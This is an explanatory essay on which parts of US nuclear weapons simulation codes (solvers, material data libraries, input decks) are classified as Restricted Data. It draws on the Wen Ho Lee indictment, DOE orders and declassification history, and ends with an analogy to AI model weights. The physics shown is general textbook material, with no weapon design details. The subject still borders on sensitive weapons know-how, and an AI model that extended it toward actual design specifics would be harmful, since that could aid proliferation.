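# Which Parts of a Nuclear Weapons Code Are Classified, and What That Suggests for AI Model Weights

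## The parts of a weapons simulation and the rules that classify information

A nuclear weapons simulation uses a computer to calculate what happens inside a nuclear device when it detonates. Weapons laboratories in the United States run these simulations to design weapons and maintain the existing arsenal, and the government keeps much of that work secret. A simulation combines a program, tables of material data and a file that describes one device, and people can store, copy and share each part separately. When a simulation is classified, which of these parts contains the secret information?

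The general methods for computing how a fluid moves or how radiation spreads are public science, but the United States classifies whole programs built to design weapons, as well as data. The common short answer, that the algorithms are open and only the data are secret, is therefore half right. The distinction has some use for AI, because anyone who wants to guard a dangerous model has to decide which of its parts to guard.

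### Source code, data files and input decks

One of the clearest public descriptions of these parts comes from the criminal case against Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, over his copying of computer files. The *Indictment* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 1999) includes a glossary of the terms that the laboratory's weapon designers used.

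In that glossary, source code is the human-readable instructions for a calculation that simulates a physical event. A computer translates these into instructions it can execute. The source code of a weapons program contains "physics packages", each for a different process: the burning of high explosive, hydrodynamics (the flow of material under pressure), the movement of radiation and of neutrons, thermonuclear burn, and the aging of a weapon in storage. A solver is the part of a program that computes one such process by a numerical method. A weapon design code is the complete program, with its solvers combined to design weapons.

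Data files hold the properties of materials at different temperatures and densities, and a set of them makes up a data library. The glossary covers three kinds:

- An equation of state gives a material's pressure and energy at each density and temperature.
- A neutron cross section gives the likelihood that a material will interact with a neutron, depending on the neutron's energy. The neutron may be absorbed, for instance, or may split a nucleus.
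- An opacity gives the likelihood that a material will absorb radiation, again at each density and temperature.

The input deck is the file that sets up the specific problem to be simulated. For a weapon, it typically contains exact dimensions and other geometry, the materials, and their condition before detonation. The same program can simulate many devices, and each needs its own deck.

### One run, from deck to result

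A harmless example shows how the parts work together. Suppose an engineer wants to know what happens when one flat aluminium plate hits another and sends a shock, a thin front of sudden compression, through the metal.

The engineer writes a short input deck: two plates, their thickness, the material, room temperature, one plate at rest and the other moving at 500 metres per second. The program reads the deck, divides each plate into thin slices called cells, and assigns every cell a starting density, temperature and velocity. It then moves the whole picture forward in very small steps of time. In each step a simple hydrodynamics solver goes through roughly the following calculation:

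1. It compares the pressures on the two sides of each cell boundary. The difference is a net force, and Newton's second law turns that into a change of velocity.
2. It moves the boundaries accordingly. A cell keeps its mass, so if it has become thinner, its density has gone up.
3. It works out how much energy the compression has added. For a small change, the energy gained per unit of mass is −*P* Δ(1/*ρ*), where *P* is the pressure and *ρ* the density.
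4. It looks up the new pressure that goes with the new density and energy, and starts again.

The fourth step uses the data library. Conservation of mass, momentum and energy applies equally to every material, so the solver also needs an equation of state to calculate how much pressure a particular material, such as aluminium, exerts when compressed. Los Alamos National Laboratory maintains a library of equation-of-state tables, which list pressure and energy by density and temperature for metals, minerals, polymers and other materials. The solver finds the nearest entries and interpolates between them.

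After thousands of steps, the program outputs a result, such as the pressure at the back of the second plate over time. To study copper instead, the engineer only has to make a small change to the deck. The program then loads a different table and uses the same solver.

Simulating the plates requires no opacities or cross sections, because radiation and neutrons play no part in the problem. A weapons simulation needs both, along with the solvers that use them, but its steps run in much the same order. The division into three isn't exact, since programmers can also write measured numbers directly into source code, but it is clear enough to ask which of these files US law protects and on what grounds.

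### Restricted Data

The main legal category is Restricted Data. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act that created it on August 1, 1946, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for government document reviewers, recounts. Congress replaced the act in 1954, mainly so that American industry could learn enough to build power reactors, but left the definition of the category largely alone. The current rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Restricted Data there means all data concerning any of three subjects:

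- the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which is essentially plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Data that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category are excepted.

New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed classified until the Department of Energy (DOE) rules on it, whereas ordinary national security information becomes classified when an official decides, under an executive order, that it needs protection. Documents that contain Restricted Data never carry a date or event for automatic declassification, although documents that contain only ordinary national security information usually do. Restricted Data can even include work that the government neither paid for nor owns, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy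 may classify such private information, and must do so in writing.

The category has three levels, based on the damage a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. Confidential is for information whose release would pose "undue risk to the common defense and security". Secret is for information whose release could cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret for information whose release could cause exceptionally grave damage. Secret Restricted Data was the most closely guarded kind in routine use in the Los Alamos weapon design division, according to an indictment in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico.

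These definitions are rather abstract. An older version of the rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification levels* (1997), gave examples that the DOE has since dropped. Detailed technical descriptions of a nuclear explosive's critical features were Top Secret if they would let a country build or substantially improve a weapon. Designs for particular components that did not reveal those features were Secret. The old text is no longer in force, but its examples suggest that the level rose with how much the information would help someone build a working weapon.

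### Who decides

Classification involves two decisions, made by different people. The Director of the DOE's Office of Classification makes the first, which is whether a fact, or a kind of fact, is Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the Director to weigh seven considerations. Some favor secrecy, such as whether publication would significantly help an adversary or terrorists develop a nuclear weapon. Others weigh against it, such as whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would make the classification system less credible, or whether publication would benefit public debate or economic growth. If there is still significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the Director must not classify the information.

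The Director starts from two lists of presumptions. Mathematics and theoretical and experimental physics are presumed unclassified. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives, including retired weapons, are presumed to be Restricted Data. So are the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if they are used mainly to design and analyse weapons. Arguments can overcome these presumptions. Software is on neither list, and a weapons program full of ordinary mathematics involves subjects from both, so the presumptions alone don't settle its status.

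The DOE writes its decisions into classification guides, which give the level for each topic. The second group, the derivative classifiers, then applies the guides to documents. They decide only whether a document reveals something that a guide (or, in limited circumstances, an already classified source document) lists as secret, not whether it ought to be secret. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) gives the standard as whether the document contains information that is the same "in substance" as what the guidance describes. Rewording a secret therefore doesn't make a file unclassified, and presumably neither does expressing it as a column of numbers.

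At Los Alamos, the derivative classifiers are nearly always senior scientists or engineers. They hold a Q clearance, the DOE's clearance for access to the most sensitive Restricted Data, and retake a test every two years. They may classify only in subjects they know. If no guide covers a topic, the question goes to the Director instead, and everyone must treat the document as at least Secret in the meantime.

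Agencies must restrict even the unclassified guides to people with a need to know. Anyone can read how the system works, but not most of the individual rulings, so court papers and officially released software are important evidence of what is and isn't classified.

### What counts as a document

The rules separate information from the thing that carries it. The Code of Federal Regulations defines information as facts or knowledge, regardless of the medium that holds them. It calls the carrier "matter", which includes physical documents and electronic data, stored or in transit. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), the order that establishes the department's classification program, defines a document just as broadly, as any recorded information in any medium. In the Los Alamos handbook, Sinkula counts computer input, memory, programs and output as documents,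 along with punch cards, tapes and disks.

Whether a file is classified therefore depends on what it reveals, not on whether it is source code or an input deck. The deck for the two aluminium plates and the deck for a warhead may have the same format and go into the same solver, but a classifier would still treat them differently because the warhead deck reveals a weapon design.

As the prosecution described them, the files in the Lee case included both classified and unclassified programs, data and problem descriptions. One archive held classified and unclassified equation-of-state and opacity files. Another held the source code of secret design programs and the complete source code of an unclassified tool for comparing test results with predictions. Of the 55 files in a third archive, 42 were unclassified shapes, test problems and simulations for explosively formed penetrators, a conventional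 munition, and 13 were Confidential files on a class of nuclear devices.

A word alone, like a file format, doesn't reliably show whether information is classified. The U.S. Department of Energy booklet lists terms that may signal Restricted Data, including "equation of state", but only in the context of nuclear weapon design, use or testing. The booklet gives the example of "barrier", which is a reason to send a document to the DOE for review if the document is about uranium enrichment, but not if it is about fences and gates. A classifier at Los Alamos is likewise supposed to consider how people use an item, what a reader could infer from it, and whether it would reveal something classified when combined with other unclassified facts.

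### Unclassified and public are different things

Sinkula notes that unclassified information may still be controlled, and that computer codes must meet special U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) requirements before public release. Export control is one such restriction. The DOE order includes export-controlled information among the unclassified material that reviewers remove from a document before releasing it.

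Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a leak does not automatically declassify information, so a fact can appear on a public website and still be Restricted Data. People with access to such data are not allowed to confirm that the fact is accurate or that it is classified, because confirmation could do more damage than the leak did. Showing that a piece of software is available on the internet is therefore not enough to show that it is unclassified.

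### The parts of an AI model

An AI model has different parts from a weapons code. Its architecture consists of its layers, the connections between them and the operations they perform. Its training data are the text, images or other material from which it learns. Its weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that the training program adjusts. They start out more or less random. The program runs the model on an example, measures the error in its output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Two models with the same architecture can behave quite differently because their weights differ. After training, the model needs only its architecture and weights to run, so the developer can store the training data elsewhere or delete them. A file of weights is recorded information, so it would count as a document under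 the DOE's definition. It is much harder to establish what the file reveals than what an input deck reveals, because no one can read a dimension or a material off a list of weights.

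## Solvers: open physics methods and classified design codes

In a weapons simulation, "algorithm" can mean a method (a set of equations and a numerical way of solving them), a general-purpose program that applies the method to whatever problem the user supplies, or a complete weapon design code. General-purpose programs are the hardest of these to classify, because the same program might simulate a reactor shield for one user and part of a warhead for another.

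### From a method to a design code

The aluminium plates of the earlier example called for one method, hydrodynamics. Transport theory is another. It works out how neutrons, X-rays or other particles travel through a material, and its basic equation keeps count of the particles moving in a single direction:

(1/*v*) ∂*ψ*/∂*t* + Ω·∇*ψ* + *σψ* = *S*

Here *ψ* measures how many particles pass through a point in the direction Ω, and *v* is their speed. The first term is the change over time, and the second is the net loss as particles stream onward. In the third, *σ* is the chance per unit distance that a particle hits something and drops out of the count. *S* adds the particles that scatter into this direction or are emitted by a source. The simplest case is a steady beam with no particles added, where the solution is *ψ* = *ψ*₀ exp(−*σx*). If *σ* is 0.5 per centimetre, about 37 percent of the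 beam gets through 2 centimetres of material.

A computer can't follow every direction, so the programmer picks a limited set. For each direction, the solver starts at the side where particles enter and works downstream cell by cell, since each cell's answer depends only on the cells upstream. Programmers call this a sweep. The solver then recalculates the scattering and sweeps again, until the numbers stop changing. Reactor engineers use such calculations for shielding, and hospital physicists use them to plan radiotherapy.

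Turning the method into a general-purpose program requires code that reads a problem, stores the mesh of cells and divides the work among processors. The resulting program still contains nothing specific to any one object.

A design code needs several solvers that run together, each changing the conditions the others work with. Its programmers must decide which processes to include, which approximations are good enough and how often the solvers should exchange results. They can learn the options from a textbook, but they need to know how weapons behave to choose well among them.

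### An old list of secret and open topics

In the 1990s the DOE released a list of what it did and did not classify about weapon design, with most subjects split into an unclassified and a classified half. Slightly shortened, the entries on physics and software were these:

| Subject | Unclassified | Classified |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrodynamics and radiation transport | Basic theory, when not applied to the design of nuclear explosives | Theory and experiments that reveal an interest in weapon design or are important to it |
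| Unstable boundaries between fluids | General analytical theory | Methods of calculating how materials mix in weapons, and the calculations themselves |
| Transport | Theory, methods and codes in general | Transport codes that an authoritative source has identified as used or useful for weapon design |
| Plasma physics | The subject as such, and its use in fusion energy, astrophysics and geophysics | Investigations that reveal classified design information |
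| Computing | Techniques not associated with weapon design | Every description, except the name, of a code developed or used for weapon design |
| Physics in design codes | That some unspecified codes include multi-dimensional hydrodynamics, radiation transport and thermonuclear fusion | No entry |
| Names and uses | The names of design codes | The fact that an unclassified code is used or useful for weapon design |
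| Codes from unclassified programs | Codes and results that reveal nothing classified | Codes or results that reveal design information or classified material properties |

Most of these divisions depend on purpose. A transport program was unclassified until someone with authority connected it to weapons. Under the entry on names and uses, a program and its name could both be public while a sentence linking the program to weapon design was secret. That restriction makes sense because there are a great many physics programs, and official word that a particular one works for weapons would save an outsider a lot of trial and error. The ban on confirming leaked facts has a similar rationale.

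In two places, the list classified methods as well as purposes. Theoretical work on hydrodynamics could be secret simply because it was important to weapon design, even if the author never mentioned a weapon. Methods of calculating how materials mix inside weapons were secret too. So the claim that "the algorithms are open" had exceptions even when limited to equations and numerical methods.

The list also used "design information" broadly, to include anything that was needed to build a device or that helped people understand how one works.

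### What has replaced the list

The list may be out of date. It treats the number, names and dates of all US nuclear tests as public, so it must be later than December 1993, when Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary first disclosed that the government had kept a fifth of them secret. That disclosure began a wider reform, described in the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997). The group reviewed the whole classification system and proposed declassification actions on 62 topics, so some of the boundaries may well have moved since.

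The current rulings are in the DOE's classification guides. At the time of the review, there were more than 50 headquarters guides and about 800 local ones. According to the *Joint DOE/DoD Topical Classification Guide for Nuclear Assembly Systems* (1997), a policy guide sets the broad outline for nuclear weapons, topical guides like this one add detail on particular aspects, and local guides deal with individual components or systems. The DOE changed this guide eight times between 1999 and 2019. Before releasing a copy to the public, DOE reviewers deleted all nine chapters of topics, including the chapter titles.

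The public regulation doesn't fill the gap, because its presumptions still leave out software. As in force in August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* presumes that "functional descriptions" of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data, and a program that reproduces how a weapon works could reasonably count as one. But a presumption is only a starting point and doesn't settle whether design codes are classified. Rulings on real programs are easier to find in the Lee case.

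### Code H and Code G

Prosecutors in that case replaced the names of the programs with letters. According to the indictment in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, Code H can be used to study the implosion of a primary, the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon. Two of the archives Lee assembled, Files 8 and 11, contained a 1993 version of Code H's source code for a Cray supercomputer. The indictment lists no input deck or data library in either file, yet it describes both files as Confidential Restricted Data.

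This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the data are secret. Measured numbers written into the source code could explain it, but the indictment mentions such numbers only for a different program, Code K.

The complete design codes in the indictment are Secret, but Code H is one step lower, at Confidential. An appendix to the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* records a long-standing practice of classifying information about whole systems as Secret and about components as Confidential. That might explain Code H's level, since it dealt with one stage of a weapon, the primary. But Code F, another program for primaries, was in a Secret archive, and the indictment doesn't explain the difference.

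Code G is a harder case. Its developers wrote it to test high-energy radiation transport, which is among the most public of the methods involved, yet both File 13 and File 14, which contained its source code, were Secret. File 13 held the source code in Fortran, a widely used programming language, with an index of its variables and a library of unclassified routines for reading material data. File 14 also held the source code, along with the libraries needed to build a working program, some unclassified utilities and a program for linking Code G's calculations to those of Code A, which simulated the second stage of a weapon.

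Code G was therefore not public even though it dealt with transport, and the unclassified material stored with it didn't lower the archive's classification level. The archive's level fits ordinary practice, since the Department of Energy review found that the department generally classified an entire document at the highest level of anything in it, without marking which parts were less sensitive. A reader who sees "Secret" on File 13 can't tell how much of the file needs that classification.

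The old list may explain the classification of the source code itself, since it classified every description of a code developed or used for weapon design. Lee's files included a primary input deck and two test problems for the second stage, all set up to run on Code G, so the program was used in weapons work, whatever its equations were. The link to Code A also suggests weapons use. But both explanations are inferences, and the classification levels come from the prosecution.

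Code C, which compared bomb tests with predictions, was unclassified, so a connection with weapons didn't automatically make a program secret. Describing it in the indictment seems to break the rule against revealing that an unclassified code is useful for weapon design. Using a letter instead of a name probably solves that problem, because readers learn that such a program exists but can't look for it.

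### Sigma 18

The DOE later listed design codes alongside the weapons themselves in a written order. A security clearance covers a broad level of information, so the department also uses numbered "Sigma" categories to limit access to nuclear weapons information according to need. *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (July 2011) created Sigma 18 for information that would allow or significantly help another country or group to make a credible weapon based on a proven US design "without nuclear testing or with minimal research and development".

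The order lists five kinds of Sigma 18 information. Three are complete designs of weapons or their stages, in enough detail for someone to copy them. The other two are programs:

- weapon design codes with one-dimensional hydrodynamics and radiation transport, together with fission or thermonuclear burn or both;
- weapon design codes with two-dimensional and three-dimensional capabilities.

The calculation with the aluminium plates was one-dimensional because everything in it depended on position along a single line. The order specifies a combination of physics for one-dimensional codes, but none for codes in two or three dimensions. In both cases the program has to be a weapon design code, so an ordinary three-dimensional program for simulating shocks in gas would not qualify.

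The inclusion of programs in Sigma 18 is a little surprising, because a design code without an input deck contains no complete design, and the order's appendix on handling Sigma 18 describes the category only in terms of complete designs. The definition makes more sense if the DOE was considering how much work each item would save its new owner. A blueprint would save the work of designing a weapon, and a good code would save many of the experiments needed to find out whether a design works.

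In practice the category made little difference to weapon scientists. The order states that Sigma 18 "is not a managed program" within the weapons enterprise, which consists of the national laboratories, production plants and test site. Anyone there who held a Q clearance and needed the information for their work could have it. Outsiders faced more obstacles:

- They needed a Top Secret clearance and formal approval, although a Secret clearance with a special briefing was enough for other Secret weapon design information.
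- They normally had to apply at least 15 working days ahead of a visit, and an approval lasted no more than a year.
- Nobody could send Sigma 18 files over SIPRNet, a government network for Secret information, which could carry ordinary Secret weapon data.

Sigma categories applied only to Secret and Top Secret information, so Sigma 18 did not cover every classified program. If Code H was still Confidential in 2011, Sigma 18 did not include it, even though it was classified source code for studying weapons.

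### The order of August 2026

On August 5, 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy replaced the 2011 order with *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), which abolished Sigma 18. A booklet the department issued in May still listed the category as current. The new order keeps three other categories. Sigma 14 and Sigma 15 concern the vulnerabilities and design of the systems that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, and Sigma 20 concerns improvised nuclear devices. The order repeats the old definition of Sigma 18, including the two entries on design codes, but gives no reason for abolishing it.

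The change mainly affects people outside the weapons enterprise, who no longer need separate approval for Sigma 18 but still need a suitable clearance and a reason to see the particular information. If a code reveals a weapon's theory of operation or the design of its components, it may also fall under Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information, a Defense Department label for the more sensitive weapon data. A reader outside the DOE's own system then needs a final Top Secret clearance and two briefings. The ban on SIPRNet now covers only the remaining Sigma categories, but any network holding weapon data must still limit each user to the data they need.

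The changes may not reach every laboratory at once. Private contractors operate Los Alamos and Livermore, and the new order binds a contractor only when it becomes part of the contract. Canceling the old order does not by itself end a contractual duty to follow it. Old files marked Sigma 18 can also keep their markings until someone alters them or prepares them for release.

The codes almost certainly remain Restricted Data, although the order never says so directly. Sigma categories subdivide information that is already classified, so removing one takes away an extra layer of control but does not declassify the information. Declassification is a separate decision. The Code of Federal Regulations assigns it to a DOE official, who must weigh the same considerations that apply when the department first classifies information. The Department of Defense (2020) also states in its handbook that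 only the DOE may declassify Restricted Data.

The rest of the order supports this reading. The sentence that removes design codes from Sigma 18 also removes complete weapon designs, and nobody would read that as declassifying them. There is also a precedent in the 2011 order, which abolished Sigma 1 and Sigma 2. Those categories had covered the theory and complete designs of thermonuclear and fission weapons, and these subjects stayed classified.

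### Programs the laboratories give away

The same laboratories publish a good deal of software. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the two laboratories that design nuclear explosives, distributes open-source libraries such as hypre, which solves very large systems of linear equations, and MFEM, which helps programmers divide a complicated shape into small elements and solve equations on them. It also distributes small programs, called proxy applications or mini-apps, that imitate how a large program uses a computer without doing that program's job.

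Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives the sizes of several of these codes. Kripke, which performs transport sweeps of the kind described above, has 4,200 lines. Laghos simulates shocks in about 2,000 lines, but relies on MFEM for much of the work. AMG2013 is larger, a 75,000-line portion of hypre.

The best known is probably LULESH, a 5,250-line hydrodynamics program. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's page *Livermore Unstructured Lagrangian Explicit Shock Hydrodynamics*, it began as one of five challenge problems for a Defense Department research program on high-performance computing. "Lagrangian" means that the cells move with the material, as the slices of the aluminium plates did.

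LULESH simulates a standard textbook problem, the Sedov blast wave, in which a burst of energy at one point drives a shock outward through a uniform gas. The problem has an exact solution. The radius of the shock is

*R* = *ξ*(*Et*²/*ρ*)^(1/5)

where *E* is the energy, *t* the time, *ρ* the initial density of the gas and *ξ* a number close to 1. Doubling the energy therefore makes the shock only about 15 percent wider at any given moment. An exact solution is useful to anyone who rewrites LULESH for a new kind of chip, because it shows whether the new version still gets the physics right.

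The Livermore report *Hydrodynamics challenge problem* says the laboratory drew the reference version of LULESH from one of its production hydrodynamics codes. The released program has only part of a simulation's solver and almost no material data or problem input. The notes to *LULESH* explain that the second version can divide its mesh into regions, but that every region contains the same ideal gas and the blast wave is still the only problem it can solve. The program needs no library of material tables because one short formula gives the pressure of an ideal gas, and it needs no detailed input deck because the problem is written into the code.

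Livermore's stated reasons for these programs concern hardware. Companies plan new chips and computers years before anyone can run a program on them, and they need to know what work the machines will do. A stand-in is small enough for their engineers to study and rewrite, and they need no security clearance to read it. In a talk, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2012) promised that its stand-ins would realistically represent the "workload, data flow and mathematical algorithms" of the full applications and would not be "toy models". This shows that the laboratory is willing to release realistic algorithms, but not that it publishes the algorithms of weapon codes, because many of the full applications are ordinary scientific programs.

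The need was pressing in the 2010s because the government was preparing for much faster computers. *What is a proxy app and why should I care?* (Richards, 2017) describes a national project that aimed for about 50 times the performance of 20-petaflop machines, or a billion billion operations per second. Programs written for older hardware might not run well on the new machines. Bergen, Payne and Womeldorff report that in 2015 the three weapons laboratories (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) used LULESH, Kripke and three other stand-ins to compare programming environments intended to let the same code run efficiently on different hardware. Each laboratory tried a different combination, and none needed to open a design code to do so.

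### What a design code adds

The claim that the algorithms are open is therefore true of most of the mathematics and a fair amount of working software, but not of design codes. This raises the question of why a program built largely from public methods would be worth keeping secret.

The Department of Energy review's discussion of what secrecy can protect suggests part of the answer. A fact of nature is hard to protect for long, because any skilled investigator can discover it independently. A human decision, such as the date of a shipment, is much easier to protect, because research will not reveal it. Technical information about how to achieve a result falls in between, because there may be several methods, and an outsider can spend years on a poor one or find a better one quickly.

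The equations of hydrodynamics and transport count as facts of nature, while a design code is closer to technical information because it records which approximations its developers chose and which effects they left out. Someone starting from the public literature would find many alternatives but no reliable way to tell which are good enough for a weapon. The review group listed information "confirming the technical merits of various approaches" to weapon development among the things the government must guard closely. It also stated the general rule: "Open communication of fundamental science does not preclude classification of implementing technology."

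The review group largely accepted that a capable country could hire good physicists and write its own code. It thought classification could delay a first nuclear weapon but not prevent one, and that it did more to make advanced designs slower and more expensive to develop. Users would also need a reason to trust the new code. The glossary in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico indictment describes thermonuclear design codes as simulating events that closely resemble the data from past nuclear tests. A country that has never tested a weapon could write a program with the same equations, but it would have no test results of its own to check the program against.

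## Data libraries: public cross sections, restricted equations of state and opacities

Unlike the ideal gas in LULESH, metals under a strong shock don't follow a short formula, so a design code has to look up their properties in tables. Neutron cross sections, equations of state and opacities are all stored as long lists of numbers describing physical properties, but the United States has published nearly all of its cross sections and still classifies many of its equations of state and opacities.

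### What the tables hold

Physicists express a cross section as an area, the size of the target that one nucleus presents to a passing neutron. The unit is the barn, or 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. A transport solver needs the chance of a collision per unit distance, the *σ* of the transport equation, so it multiplies the area *s* by the number of nuclei *N* in a cubic centimetre:

*σ* = *Ns*

Aluminium has about 6.0 × 10²² nuclei per cubic centimetre and a cross section of about 1.7 barns for slow neutrons. That makes *σ* about 0.10 per centimetre, so a slow neutron travels roughly 10 centimetres between collisions.

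A cross section can change very sharply with the neutron's energy. At certain energies, called resonances, a heavy nucleus may be hundreds of times likelier to absorb a neutron than at energies just above or below. A detailed file can therefore contain many thousands of points. Many solvers save time by sorting neutrons into energy groups and using one average for each group:

*s*(group) = ∫ *s*(*E*) *φ*(*E*) d*E* / ∫ *φ*(*E*) d*E*

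Here *φ* measures how many neutrons are travelling at energy *E*, and both integrals run over the energies in the group. The average depends on *φ*, which differs from machine to machine. A table of group averages may therefore contain information about the application it was made for, even if the underlying data are public.

In the aluminium-plate calculation, the program had each cell's density and energy, but equation-of-state tables are indexed by density and temperature, so it had to find the temperature first. Suppose that, at the cell's density, the table's energy is 90 kilojoules per kilogram higher at 400 kelvin than at 300 kelvin. If the cell's energy is 45 kilojoules per kilogram above the 300-kelvin value, the program sets the temperature to 350 kelvin and the pressure halfway between the two listed values. If the density also falls between two entries, the program interpolates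 in density too. Some researchers now train neural networks to replace such tables, but the networks must still supply the solver with the same pressure.

Opacity tables also go by density and temperature, with the complication that a material absorbs some wavelengths of radiation far more strongly than others. A detailed table has a value for each wavelength. A simpler one has a single average, often the Rosseland mean, which favors the wavelengths that get through most easily. For a few broad bands of wavelengths it is roughly

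1/*κ*(mean) = *w*₁/*κ*₁ + *w*₂/*κ*₂ + …

where each *κ* is the opacity in one band and the weights *w* add up to 1. With two equally weighted bands whose opacities are 1 and 100, the mean is about 2. Most of the radiation gets out through the clear band, and nobody could work out from the 2 alone how strongly the other band absorbs. This turns out to matter for classification, because the government has released averages while withholding the detail behind them.

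### ENDF/B

The main US library of evaluated nuclear data is the Evaluated Nuclear Data File (ENDF/B). The Cross Section Evaluation Working Group, a collaboration of national laboratories, universities and companies, has produced it since the 1960s. The National Nuclear Data Center at Brookhaven National Laboratory coordinates the work and puts the files online for anyone to download. The latest major release, ENDF/B-VIII.1, came out in August 2024 and succeeded a version from 2018.

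Two laboratories that measure the same reaction usually get slightly different answers, and some energies have no measurements. To produce "evaluated" data, an evaluator compares the experiments, fills the gaps with nuclear theory and recommends one set of values. The working group then uses the new files to simulate well-documented experiments, such as small assemblies of uranium that just sustain a chain reaction, and checks whether the simulations match the experimental results.

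Physicists at Los Alamos and Livermore evaluate many of the entries in ENDF/B, including some for uranium and plutonium isotopes, and both laboratories use the library in their own calculations. Los Alamos also publishes NJOY, a widely used program that converts ENDF/B into group averages and other forms that solvers can read. A data library can therefore remain public even when weapons laboratories use it and it depends on their work.

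### SESAME

The Los Alamos equation-of-state library is called SESAME, and the laboratory has been building it since the 1970s. Each material has an identification number, with a set of tables under it. The tables usually come from a model that adds three pressures:

*P*(*ρ*, *T*) = *P*(cold) + *P*(nuclei) + *P*(electrons)

The cold pressure is the material's resistance to being squeezed at absolute zero, and depends only on the density *ρ*. The other two terms come from the motion of the nuclei and the electrons as the temperature *T* rises. A modeller chooses a theory for each term and adjusts its constants until the total agrees with experiments, many of which resemble the collision of the two plates. Everywhere else, the table contains calculated values. The file is a smooth grid of numbers, and a user can't tell from it which ones lie close to a measurement.

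The software is more open than the data. Anyone can download the source code of EOSPAC, the Los Alamos routines that read and interpolate SESAME tables. The laboratory has also released singularity-eos, a newer package that can use either tables or simple formulas. Neither includes the SESAME library. Los Alamos supplies unclassified tables for common materials on request, so they are less freely available than ENDF/B.

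Some opacities are also public. Los Alamos runs a website with tables for the 30 lightest elements, hydrogen to zinc, which astronomers use to model stars.

### How cross sections became public

Cross sections, equations of state and opacities all started out secret. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, describes all atomic-energy information in the Manhattan Project as "born classified". The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions* (2002) lists what the government has released since. The department marked this edition for official use only but gave it to the Federation of American Scientists after a Freedom of Information Act request, according to the Federation's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002*.

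The list is much better for tracing when something became public than for determining today's rules. It copies old decisions nearly word for word, often without their context, and its compilers warn that they may have missed some. Classifiers are supposed to rely on it only as a last resort.

In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, asked Richard Tolman, a dean at the California Institute of Technology, to work out what information could be released. Tolman's committee produced a guide in March 1946 that released the nuclear properties of "non-classified substances". Officials from the United States, Britain and Canada met in 1947 to revise it. Their 1948 guide released the properties of many more isotopes but withheld the main facts about fission in the heaviest elements, such as how many neutrons each fission releases.

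The 1950 decisions were oddly fine-grained. The government released the likelihood that a slow neutron will split uranium-235, to any accuracy, but nothing about how often it absorbs one without splitting. For several other isotopes of uranium and plutonium, officials could confirm that this kind of absorption happened, but not how often.

Some of the data kept secret in 1950 concerned reactors more than bombs. The government withheld the cross section of xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons in a running reactor. It also withheld any measurement showing that carbon absorbed fewer slow neutrons than a stated value. Reactor builders used graphite, a form of carbon, to slow neutrons down, and impurities in it absorb neutrons. A very low figure would presumably have shown how pure American graphite was.

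Secrecy about fission cross sections became harder to justify once other countries had their own reactors and accelerators. At a 1955 United Nations conference in Geneva, scientists from several countries, including the Soviet Union, presented their own measurements of these cross sections, and the results agreed closely.

According to the U.S. Department of Energy list, the government released all nuclear data in 1959 except a set of lithium cross sections for fast neutrons and any data from weapon tests that would reveal something significant about the explosions. The government released the lithium data in 1961, a year before it declassified the fact that some thermonuclear weapons contain lithium. The list doesn't show the exception for weapon tests as lifted. That exception depends on where a number came from, not on which isotope it describes.

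### How equations of state and opacities became partly public

Equations of state and opacities took longer to declassify, and the process is unfinished. Many of the decisions refer to an element's atomic number, the number of protons in its nucleus, which is 92 for uranium and 94 for plutonium. They also refer to pressure in bars. One bar is about atmospheric pressure at sea level, and the pressure at the centre of the Earth is about 3.6 million bars, or 3.6 megabars.

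| Year | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Theoretical methods for finding equations of state and opacities, if shown on declassified subjects | The methods applied to classified subjects |
| 1950 | Experimental studies of equations of state for elements below atomic number 90 | Studies whose methods reveal how to use items critical to building weapons |
| 1967 | Equation-of-state studies for all elements | Studies under conditions that reveal classified information |
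| 1972 | Equations of state and opacities of certain materials | Materials that matter to weapon design |
| 1983 | Calculated equations of state for all materials below atomic number 72, and for heavier ones at some pressures | Heavier materials at pressures where the data would help a weapon designer |
| 1989 | Static measurements on neptunium and plutonium up to 20,000 bars, and on still heavier elements up to 1 megabar | Measurements at higher pressures |
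| 1993 | Average opacities for all elements up to a stated temperature, as part of a release on laser fusion | Detailed opacities of heavy elements at high temperatures |
| 2005 or 2006 | Equations of state for one class of actinide compounds, at any pressure | No entry |
| Probably 2018 | Equations of state for atomic numbers 72 to 89, above 10 megabars | No entry |

Physicists could publish methods for calculating opacities from 1946, but the government released data piecemeal over the next 70 years. The 1967 decision is almost circular, since it releases whatever doesn't reveal classified information. A physicist outside the government could not have used it to decide whether a particular table was safe to publish.

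The 1989 limits are more informative because they show that secrecy did not simply increase with atomic number. The limit on static pressure, which is applied by squeezing a sample steadily instead of hitting it with a shock, was 50 times higher for the elements beyond plutonium than for plutonium itself. Data on the heavier elements were therefore less restricted, most likely because plutonium is a weapon material and most of the heavier elements are mainly of research interest.

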